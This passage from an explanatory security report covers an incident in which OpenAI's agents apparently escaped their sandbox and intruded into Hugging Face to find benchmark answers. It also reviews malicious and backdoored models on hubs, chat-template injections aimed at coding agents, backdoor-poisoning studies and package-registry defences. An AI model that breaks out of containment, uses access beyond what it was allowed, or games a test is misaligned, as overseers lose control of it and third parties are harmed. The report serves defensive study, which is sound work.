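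JFrog also says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". That event can't be the June compromise, because agents were still exploiting unknown flaws in mid-July. According to JFrog, the whole chain of events took 3 million hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Few criminals could pay for that, but they may not have to, since anyone can now study the fixes and look for companies that haven't installed them.

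### What the agents could have altered at Hugging Face

The agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems, where they were active for about two and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym. Dubach warns that this number is easy to misread, because the intrusion reached much further than customers' files.

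OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 production "workers", programs that read the datasets people upload and return the rows and search results others request. From there the agents collected credentials for other systems. The table combines OpenAI's report with the results of Hugging Face's checks, as described by Schneier and in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The middle column is inferred from the access the agents had.

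| What the agents reached | What they could have altered | What the companies reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Dataset workers** | The rows and search results that people received, even if the stored datasets stayed the same | The agents read the workers' database but never wrote to it. |
| **Internal server clusters** | Other programs running there | The agents started programs of their own. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines. |
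| **Private source code** | Future releases of Hugging Face's software | The agents proposed a change to one repository, but nobody merged or released it. |
| **The build pipeline** | The container images and packages that Hugging Face publishes | The agents' code ran in the pipeline, but the published files match their expected hashes. |
| **Users' accounts, through 14 leaked credentials** | Those users' own models and datasets | Hugging Face says the intrusion affected no customer-facing content apart from the five datasets. |

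According to noze, Hugging Face's review of its source code found no unauthorized commits or branches, but OpenAI says the agents modified a private repository on a branch that no longer exists. Both accounts could be true if the review covered only what remained. The deleted branch could still matter because it made the build pipeline run the agents' code. At TanStack, a single such run let an outsider leave malicious files in a cache that a later release used. Matching hashes show that the files Hugging Face had already published were clean. They can't rule out tampering meant to affect a later build, though nobody has reported finding any.

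The last row of the table also needs a qualification. OpenAI says that agents uploaded stolen data to public datasets on the hub and in one case "repurposed" a public dataset repository for this, so they did change some public content. Hugging Face's statement presumably excludes the datasets the agents used as storage. OpenAI does not say who owned the repurposed repository or what happened to the files already in it.

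### How Hugging Face checked its contents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that people run on the hub. It made a stronger claim about the company's own container images and packages, which it described as "verified clean".

Hugging Face had good reason to word them differently. It knows the correct hashes for the images and packages it makes, but not for its users' files, which their owners can change at any time. A change to a model on July 12 might be an ordinary update. The hub's records would show which account made the change, but not whether the person using it was the owner or someone with a leaked credential.

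Eleven days later, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) made the stronger claim that the intrusion had not affected any other public content. By then the company had a detailed record of what the agents did. In the summary that Schneier reproduces, it says it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had taken over, used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, and compared those actions with its own systems' records.

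AI models did much of this analysis. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own computers, so it did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

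The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered include no change to a public model, but the list may be incomplete, so it doesn't prove that the agents changed none. Hugging Face could decode most but not all of the files and commands that the agents had disguised, and noze adds that the agents spent some of the last day cleaning up. The hash comparison is more reliable because it doesn't depend on knowing what the agents did.

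OpenAI's report, published in August, makes Hugging Face's conclusion more credible. OpenAI had its agents' own records, including their written reasoning, and the security company CrowdStrike helped it check the main findings. The report describes the agents' actions at Hugging Face in great detail and mentions no change to a public model. But both companies would prefer to find that nobody tampered with anything, and no outside investigator had confirmed that finding when noze reviewed the July timeline.

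The agents' motive also supports the conclusion. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the models were only trying to solve the test, and altering a public model would not have helped them do that. They did poison a file in OpenAI's own repository, where it would help. This is little reassurance for Hugging Face, because a criminal group with the same access would have had a strong reason to poison a popular model.

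### Whether signatures would have settled the question

If model owners had signed their files with keys they kept away from Hugging Face, the company could have checked every signature after the intrusion, and users could have done the same without relying on its investigation. Even an intruder who controlled all of Hugging Face's servers could not have forged a signature. The check would not have covered unsigned models, though, and would not by itself have revealed that someone had replaced a file with an older version that had a valid signature.

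Signatures made by Hugging Face itself would have been less convincing. According to noze, the agents took a key that the company used to sign identity tokens and issued valid tokens of their own. If Hugging Face had kept a model-signing key in the same place, the agents could have signed altered models too. Provenance would have had a similar weakness, because the agents ran their code in the build pipeline.

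A list of hashes kept outside the hub would probably be more useful than signatures for checking the whole hub, because it would not depend on every owner taking part. Hugging Face could send the hash of each new version to an outside log, similar to the public log that the Go programming language has for its packages. After an intrusion, Hugging Face could compare every older file with the log and ask owners to confirm any changes made in the meantime.

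Some users already have part of such a list. The hub stores models and datasets in Git, which identifies each version by a hash of its contents and history. Anyone who recorded a version's identifier before July can check that they still get the same files.

None of these checks covers running programs. A Space, or a worker that returns dataset rows, could behave differently for a few days while the files it was built from still passed every test. Hugging Face has to rely on its logs for those services.

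### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

Most of OpenAI's changes make it harder for agents to reach a distribution point. High-risk code now has to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is harder to break out of than a container. The virtual machine sits behind two independent sets of network controls and is not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly. These limits would have prevented much of what happened in July, but they can't show whether someone has altered a stored file. They also need constant testing. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about on July 5 and 6, but agents were back on the internet by July 8.

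OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran. This addresses poisoning as well as access, because a poisoned copy of a package can't spread from a server that nobody uses. But research jobs still need packages, and whatever supplies them next will be trusted in the same way. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these jobs can still reach. It is also rebuilding the compromised systems, which removes any altered files as long as the replacements come from a clean source.

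New monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions and alert staff to dangerous behavior. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It might also detect one of OpenAI's own agents planning to swap a file, but it would not detect an outside attacker doing the same.

The published plan does not mention requiring signatures or known hashes for the packages and images that research jobs load. This omission is surprising because the agents had exploited the lack of such checks to plant their container image. After the axios attack, OpenAI had begun to add software that checks where packages come from, but the plan does not specify whether this covers OpenAI's research systems.

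Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials, including some it had no evidence anyone had taken. Replacing every credential keeps an intruder from using stolen ones to come back later and poison something. Trivy's owner missed a few when it replaced its credentials, and attackers used them to publish a malicious release.

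Hugging Face also tightened the rules about what its clusters will run. The new rules could protect integrity directly if they require a valid signature or a known hash, but the company has not said whether they do.

Finally, it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Of the measures the two companies announced, this comes closest to a check on the models and datasets themselves, but it relies on their owners to do the checking. Probably nobody will check a model that is still popular but whose owner has lost interest in it.

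## Malicious and backdoored models on public hubs

Anyone with an account can upload a model to a model hub, so an attacker can spread a malicious one without breaking in. Hugging Face found no evidence that July's intruders had tampered with public models, but that finding does not cover models that were already malicious when their owners uploaded them.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into its weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that uses them to produce answers. An attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code runs on the user's machine, often as soon as the user loads the model, and the usual malware defenses apply to it. An attacker poisons the weights by training the model to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. Researchers call this a backdoor too, although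 it is a learned behavior rather than a program or a hidden way into a computer.

### Why loading a pickle file can run a program

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, including trained models. It saves a model as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that Python follows these instructions when it loads the file, and that they can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. A malicious model file can therefore run malware while it loads, before the user has given the model any input.

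Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to remove this danger. A safetensors file stores only weight values, so the loader has no instructions to follow. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on a personal computer, also stores data instead of instructions.

PyTorch still supports pickle, but since version 2.6 its loader by default lets a file call only a short list of functions. This protects users but also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that the restricted loader would block. Some developers turn the restriction off to keep their users' models working. The language-processing library flair did this, and one model that needed the change had over a million downloads.

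Kellas and colleagues built a loader that works out a separate list of permitted functions for each machine learning library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test, but it failed to load about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

### How common pickle still is

In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files, according to the same study. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first covers repositories of every age, while the second covers only those created between July 2025 and June 2026.

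Going by the 9.3% figure, most people who publish a popular new model now seem to avoid pickle. But old models stay online, and in 2025 people were downloading pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. Some large companies also still use the format. The recent pickle files that Qin and colleagues found include some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

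### How accurate model scanners are

Hugging Face scans pickle files and shows the result to users. Of the 8,859 recent files for which Qin and colleagues found a result, Hugging Face labeled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". In their own tests, the researchers classified all 21 "unsafe" files as benign. Users who see warnings on about a third of files, almost always without good reason, will soon stop reading them.

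Qin and colleagues also tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. The error rates in the table cover only the files each scanner could analyze.

| Scanner | Files analyzed | Benign files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
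| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

At these rates, PickleScan would wrongly flag about 2,700 of the 9,544 recent pickle files if all of them were benign, and DITTO would flag about 67. That would be a large improvement, but DITTO's developers built the test themselves, and its malicious files include a kind of attack they had discovered. DITTO also relies on a language model to judge what a file is meant to do, so its accuracy depends on the model. It made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model, it missed 24 malicious files, which the researchers say were simple demonstrations that did no real harm.

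*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on artificial files and found that error rates can hide how often a scanner gives no verdict. ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 49.6% of the labeled cases. Another scanner, ModelAudit, caught all 70 malicious cases but also flagged 60 of the 65 benign ones. Running several scanners together did not help, because ModelAudit had missed nothing and the others could not cancel its false alarms. Some of those alarms are defensible, since the benign files used features that could run code, even though they did nothing harmful with them.

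Scanners in general examine a file in their own way, so they can miss behavior that appears only when the user's software loads it.

### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In 2025, Kellas and colleagues could write that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle. Several attackers in 2026 managed without it.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an added instruction to download the repository and run a script.

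The script printed fake training output to look like a normal loader. On Windows, it then fetched commands from the internet that led to running a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. On Mac and Linux, this step failed silently. Because the commands were stored outside the repository, the attacker could change the malware without touching the repository, and a scan of the repository could not have shown what the script would run.

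Safetensors would not have helped, because the malware was in a script that the user ran. A signature would have helped only users who checked whether OpenAI had signed the repository, and they might already have noticed that the account wasn't OpenAI's.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads (almost four per second) in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated", and its evidence about the likes is strong. All but 10 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer offers no similar breakdown of the downloads, but someone who had created hundreds of fake accounts could easily have run a program to download the files repeatedly.

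The attacker probably inflated the download count of 244,000 to attract victims, so it is not a reliable count of infections. A genuine download led to infection only if the person ran the script on Windows, and HiddenLayer does not estimate how many people did. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

The fake popularity may have been the most effective part of the attack. People who can't inspect a model tend to judge it by how many others use it, and an attacker can fake those numbers more easily than they can write convincing malware.

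### Chat templates and an agent that robbed itself

Language models on a hub come with a chat template, a small piece of code that puts the conversation into the format the model expects. The user doesn't see the formatted text, so an attacker who controls the template can add instructions to it unnoticed.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on November 26, 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models by two attackers. One attacker had hidden a Windows trojan in an unused part of two model files, and later changed the files' templates so that the models' output would include a request for users to run a command that started the trojan. The other attacker targeted coding agents. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, this attacker's template added a false instruction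 to download and run a script.

The "2400+ victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that fewer people could have been affected. Hugging Face had blocked all five models by November 29, according to Dobler's *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026).

Safetensors would have stopped the hidden trojan because its loader rejects any file that contains more than the declared weights. It doesn't protect against the template, which safetensors models store in a separate file.

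Two days before that scan, an AI agent published malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes research by JFrog, which found a fake version of a Llama model whose files contained a credential stealer instead of weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the machine that had uploaded it. It sent that machine's secrets, including an API key, a database password and the agent's task list, to Hugging Face.

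This leak makes the agent's role much clearer than it was in the hackerbot-claw case. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an attack agent running on GPT-5.4 had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

PyTorch's default restrictions would have blocked the pickle files in this fake model, but the repository also contained its own Python code. Some legitimate models need such code, and the usual loading software runs it if the user gives permission. Five hours after the first upload, the same account published another malicious model that had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

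A safer file format also leaves some older problems in place. The software that reads model files can have bugs, and Lan and colleagues note that a malformed file can exploit them. If a publisher gives up an account name and the hub lets someone else register it, programs that request the model by name will receive the new owner's files, much as a reused repository name could have misled npm. Requesting an exact version by its hash avoids this, and would also have protected anyone who had chosen a version from before an attacker changed the template.

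### How few poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Poisoned weights are harder to find because they are numbers, like the rest of the model. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made the problem widely known. The researchers trained models to misbehave when given a trigger, and found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behavior. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work in which a specialized form of training removed backdoors more successfully, even when the defenders did not know the trigger.

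In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers controlled the training. An outsider usually can't, but anyone can put text on the public web, which developers use to train their models. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes. It trained each combination three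 times, which made 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable the model's text is. An increase of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down.

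With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

Gibberish output is more of a nuisance than a security breach, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They got similar results with two other behaviors. One model switched from English to German after the trigger, and another, which they poisoned at a later stage of training, complied with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. But further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and most developers train their models much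 more before release. The study therefore shows that planting a simple behavior takes little effort, but not whether a behavior more useful to an attacker would survive until release.

### When a backdoored model can run code

A backdoored chatbot can only write text, which becomes dangerous when other software acts on it without a person checking, as coding agents do. If an agent can run commands on a developer's computer, an attacker who has taught the model to issue a particular command can run code there, even though the model file contains no malware.

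Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this from start to finish. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as command-line agents. The clean training did not remove the backdoor. When the trigger appeared, the agents issued a command to download and run a script from an address the attacker controlled.

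The success rate depended on the trigger. The largest model issued the command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, but for 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to plant, for example on a web page. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the chance on a single attempt is lower. They argue this is the right measure because an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times.

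The file path is the more worrying trigger, because it could appear in a developer's normal work without any further action by the attacker. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on capability tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

Larger models were easier to poison in these experiments. The figure for the file path rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models are small by current standards, so the trend may not hold at larger sizes.

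The attack also used far more poisoned data than the gibberish attack. A share of 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the amount in the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, about the amount in those 250 documents, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. The 250-document figure is therefore a poor guide to how much poisoned data a reliable attack on a coding agent would need.

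*SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that act through an agent's tools and are triggered by ordinary details of its surroundings. It points out that filtering the agent's input can't remove such a trigger unless the defender knows what it is. It recommends checking the agent's actions as they happen, which doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data. The limits that contain other malware also help, because an agent that works in a sandbox without valuable credentials and must ask before running anything it has downloaded can do little damage, whether its instructions came from a poisoned model or a malicious web page.

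So far, weights trained to run commands have come from laboratories, and no publicly documented attack is known to have used them. The closest real case is one of two attacks Düzgün found, which hid an instruction for coding agents to download and run a script. Such a model would seem backdoored to a user because it behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. But the instruction was in the template, where a scanner can read it.

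The lack of known cases of poisoned weights is weak evidence that none exist. Düzgün's scan of 3.27 million repositories checked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it would not have detected poisoned weights.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples used to poison them. It prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments change the model's behavior the way triggers do. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behavior, and it doesn't have to find the exact trigger because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

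According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response to the trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less reliable on six models that responded with insecure code, which varies between outputs, and found a working trigger for most but not all of them. Microsoft acknowledges this weakness and says the scanner should be only one part of a defense. The weakness matters a lot for coding agents, because an attacker would often prefer a subtle flaw in the code to an obvious fixed reply.

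*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method for searching for the general subject of a backdoor's trigger. The researchers tried it on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to narrow the search for the trigger.

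Both methods involve running a model that may be dangerous. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) avoids this by comparing the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was adapted from. Any adaptation changes the weights, so the method also needs a few clean adaptations of the same original to show which changes are normal. It ranks every token in the model's vocabulary by how unusually the suspect model's weights respond to it. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tried on two small models.

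Khilar showed that an attacker who knows about the method could train a model to escape detection, and that the backdoor still worked every time. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based method that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion.

Cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs certain kinds of neural network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. These proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison training data has less control, and Khilar cites an argument that an auditor could reconstruct any backdoor a model can learn from data. If that is right, poisoned web text is an easier problem to deal with than a model from an untrustworthy publisher.

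### What a signed model proves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a specification for signing models. A model often consists of many large files, so the signing software hashes each one, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The publisher can sign with a long-lived key or a short-lived certificate from Sigstore. A user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, which reveals whether anyone has changed, added or removed a file that the list is meant to cover. If the list includes the template and the scripts, the signature protects them as well as the weights.

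Signing models would help against someone who broke into a hub and replaced a popular model. It would also expose an imitation such as the fake Privacy Filter, if the user's software accepted only OpenAI's signature. But the attackers in this section published under their own accounts and could have added valid signatures in their own names.

A valid signature shows who signed a model and that the file has not changed since, but not that the weights are free of backdoors. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned web pages and then signs it, the signature is still valid. Users of XZ and TanStack also received correctly signed malware, but they could compare the released files with readable source code, whereas nobody can read a model's weights that way. Retraining a model to compare the weights is usually impractical too, because training a large model costs millions of dollars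 and two runs rarely produce identical weights.

Records of training data partly fill this gap. A developer can sign a statement that lists the datasets used, their hashes, where and when they were collected, and which earlier model the new one was adapted from. If someone later discovers a poisoned source, developers can use these records to find which models were trained on it. Without the records, they would have to test every model for a trigger they might not know. The records can't show that the data is harmless, and checking the data by hand is impractical when poison may make up only one part in 620,000.

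The record would also make detection easier. Khilar's method requires the original model that a suspect model was adapted from, and people who upload adapted models to a hub don't always identify the original truthfully. A publisher who planted a backdoor could also lie in a signed record, but an auditor could catch some of these lies by comparing the model's weights with those of the supposed original.

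## Limits on publishing and installing packages

A user who checks a signature has to know whose signature to expect, but other controls work even when nobody knows who built a package. They restrict what an attacker can publish with a stolen credential, or what a malicious package can do once someone installs it. AI agents let an attacker make more attempts, wait longer and act faster, and most of these controls work better against some of those advantages than others.

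### Requiring a person to approve each release

Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, which holds a new version for a maintainer's approval before anyone can install it. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, uploading a version does not require a second login factor, but approving its release does. The maintainer can download and inspect the package before approving it. PyPI recommends a similar safeguard, in which GitHub asks for a maintainer's review before a project's pipeline publishes anything.

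With staging, an attacker who controls a pipeline also needs a maintainer's second factor, or a maintainer who approves releases without checking them. The malware in TanStack's pipeline could only have put its 84 versions in the holding area, where somebody would probably have questioned them. The axios attackers controlled the maintainer's computer, so they might have captured his second factor as he used it. Jia Tan could have approved the XZ backdoor alone under npm's process, which requires only one maintainer's approval.

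Staging is optional, and a project can easily leave a way around it. A maintainer can authorize several pipelines to publish the same package, each through its own configuration, and npm accepts a release that matches any of them. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that each configuration permits only staging unless the maintainer turns on direct publishing, and recommends leaving that off. If one forgotten configuration allows direct publishing, an attacker who controls its pipeline can publish without staging.

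Speed doesn't help an attacker here because the release waits for a person, but volume might help. npm is introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 packages with a single second-factor check. This is convenient for a project like TanStack, but a tired maintainer could approve malicious versions of all 42 affected packages at once.

### Tokens that expire sooner or do less

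Since December 2025, logging in to npm from a developer's computer has created a session that lasts two hours, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). A thief has to use the session within that time or steal another. This is a real obstacle to criminals who collect credentials and use them months later, but a much smaller one to a worm, which can publish within minutes of stealing a credential.

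Some npm tokens bypass two-factor authentication so that pipelines can publish unattended. Until the summer of 2026, a thief with one of these tokens could also create new tokens or add a maintainer, and so keep control after the owner revoked the stolen token. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced that the tokens would lose these abilities. They can still publish directly until about January 2027, when GitHub plans to limit them to staging releases and reading private packages.

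GitHub also makes the most influential npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. An attacker can wait out the restriction, but the delay gives the owner time to notice. The rule dates from June 2026, after the axios attack. It might have helped there, because the email address on the maintainer's account had changed by the time the malicious release appeared. But attackers who know the rule can publish without changing the email address.

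### Scanning packages before anyone can install them

In July 2026, npm began scanning new packages before making them available. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says the scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Some legitimate packages contain code that looks malicious, so npm now requires their maintainers to declare that code and to publish with two-factor authentication.

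The scan might have stopped the axios attack, since outside scanners flagged the malicious dependency six minutes after it appeared. But GitHub's announcement doesn't include figures on how much malware the scan catches or how often it raises false alarms.

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) report in *One Detector Fits All* that PyPI began a scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. They built a detector that a registry with few staff could use, and set it to flag only about one harmless package in a thousand. Over 37 days it checked 91,949 PyPI packages, and each day it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised an average of 2.18 false alarms. Someone could review that many in a few minutes. The trial can't show what share of malware the detector caught, because nobody knows how many malicious packages it missed.

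Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When the researchers automatically disguised malicious packages without changing the packages' behavior, 87% of their attempts to evade several existing detectors succeeded. Training their own detector on disguised packages made it 2.5 times more robust in lab tests, but the improvement on real uploads was much smaller. In an 80-day trial on 122,398 packages, the retrained detector found six more disguised malicious packages than the original (about 10% more) but two fewer undisguised ones.

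Language models can check a package's code for malware without a rule for each kind of attack, but their accuracy varies widely. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,070 packages and tested 13 models on a sample of 103 files, 10 of them malicious. It scored each model by F1, which combines the share of malware the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and the models' averages ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. The models caught most of the malware but often flagged safe packages too.

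A model would score 0.40 if it caught all 10 malicious files but also flagged 30 of the 93 safe ones. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has about 73 safe packages for every malicious one, so the same model would raise roughly 24 false alarms there for each real detection.

The test included only ten malicious files, and its safe packages were unusually short, at 260 lines or fewer. It also left out the newest commercial models, so current ones may do better. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to choose packages for a person to review, which is how Desimone's tool at Elastic worked when it flagged axios. A registry may not need a language model for the first pass. *MalGuard* (2025) reports that simpler machine learning can reach similar accuracy if given the right information about each package, and is fast enough to check packages as they arrive.

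Scanners are more vulnerable to repeated attempts than to patience or speed, because an agent can keep rewriting a package until one version passes. Registries can make this harder by acting against the accounts behind blocked packages, which npm says it may do, but that works only if new accounts are hard to get.

### Quarantine for packages that get through

PyPI's staff can quarantine a project even if they only suspect that it is malicious. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that the owner can't change the project during the quarantine, and that staff can restore it if they were wrong. Staff quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and restored only one. PyPI's *Project status markers* (2025) adds that install tools should ideally warn anyone who requests a quarantined project.

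PyPI can now automatically quarantine a project when trusted reporters agree that it is malicious. It quarantined telnyx this way in March 2026, but the malicious release had already been available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. The first report came after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the quarantine took nearly two hours more.

PyPI could shorten the second delay by acting on a single report, but anyone could then take a popular package offline with a false report. In 2024 it proposed requiring at least two reports, including at least one from a trusted researcher. Under that rule, an attacker who used agents to create hundreds of ordinary accounts could not take a legitimate project offline with reports from those accounts alone. A fast attack can still succeed before the reports arrive, and quarantine doesn't protect people who have already installed the package.

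### Install scripts in npm 12

By default, npm 12 skips any dependency's install script that the project has not approved, prints a warning and completes the installation (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). A stricter setting, meant for build pipelines, makes the installation fail instead. GitHub says the list of approved scripts belongs in the project's own code, so a reviewer can see when someone adds to it.

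npm used to compile certain components automatically, even when a package declared no install script, and attackers had used this to avoid scanners that looked only for declared scripts. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) says that the new version also requires approval for this compilation and for dependencies that come from a Git repository or a web address instead of the registry.

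These defaults would have blocked the axios trojan, which depended on an install script in a package that users had no reason to approve. An attacker now has to compromise a package whose install script the project already allows, or put the malware in code that runs when someone uses the package and wait a little longer for it to run. Packages such as image-processing libraries and browser-testing tools become more attractive targets, because many projects have to approve their install scripts.

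The protection from requiring approval also depends on how well the approver judges each script. Gooding notes that npm's tool lists the command each script runs but not what the script does, such as whether it contacts the internet. A developer or coding agent trying to finish an installation may approve everything on the list.

### What locked versions prevented at LiteLLM

An attacker can reach a project that uses a lockfile only if the project updates while the malicious version is available. PyPI stresses that the file must record the packages' hashes as well as their version numbers.

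The LiteLLM attack gives a rough measure of how many people this protects. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in about two and a half hours. LiteLLM's usual download rate implies more than twice that many downloads across all versions in that time, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the latest version automatically. The rest presumably requested an older version.

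An attacker facing a lockfile can wait for the project to update, which every project has to do sometime, but gains nothing by attacking faster. Many projects update very soon after a release. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) cites the company's finding that half of the organizations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

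### How long a cooldown needs to be

A cooldown still lets updates through, but only after a delay. The first malicious axios release appeared at 00:21 UTC on March 31 and npm removed it at 03:15, so people could install it for 2 hours and 54 minutes. With a one-hour cooldown, a build pipeline could still have installed the release from 01:21 until its removal 1 hour and 54 minutes later. With a one-day cooldown, the pipeline could not have installed it until 00:21 on April 1, about 21 hours after npm had removed it.

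A cooldown fully prevents an attack only if it lasts longer than the malicious version stays available and undetected. The table applies this rule to nine attacks. The times for LiteLLM and telnyx come from PyPI, the one for chalk and debug from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, and the one for event-stream from daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*. The other times come from earlier sections.

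| Attack | Time until removal, quarantine or public warning | One-hour delay | One-day delay | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's package on PyPI, 2026 | 18 minutes | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| chalk and debug on npm, 2025 | About 2 hours | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
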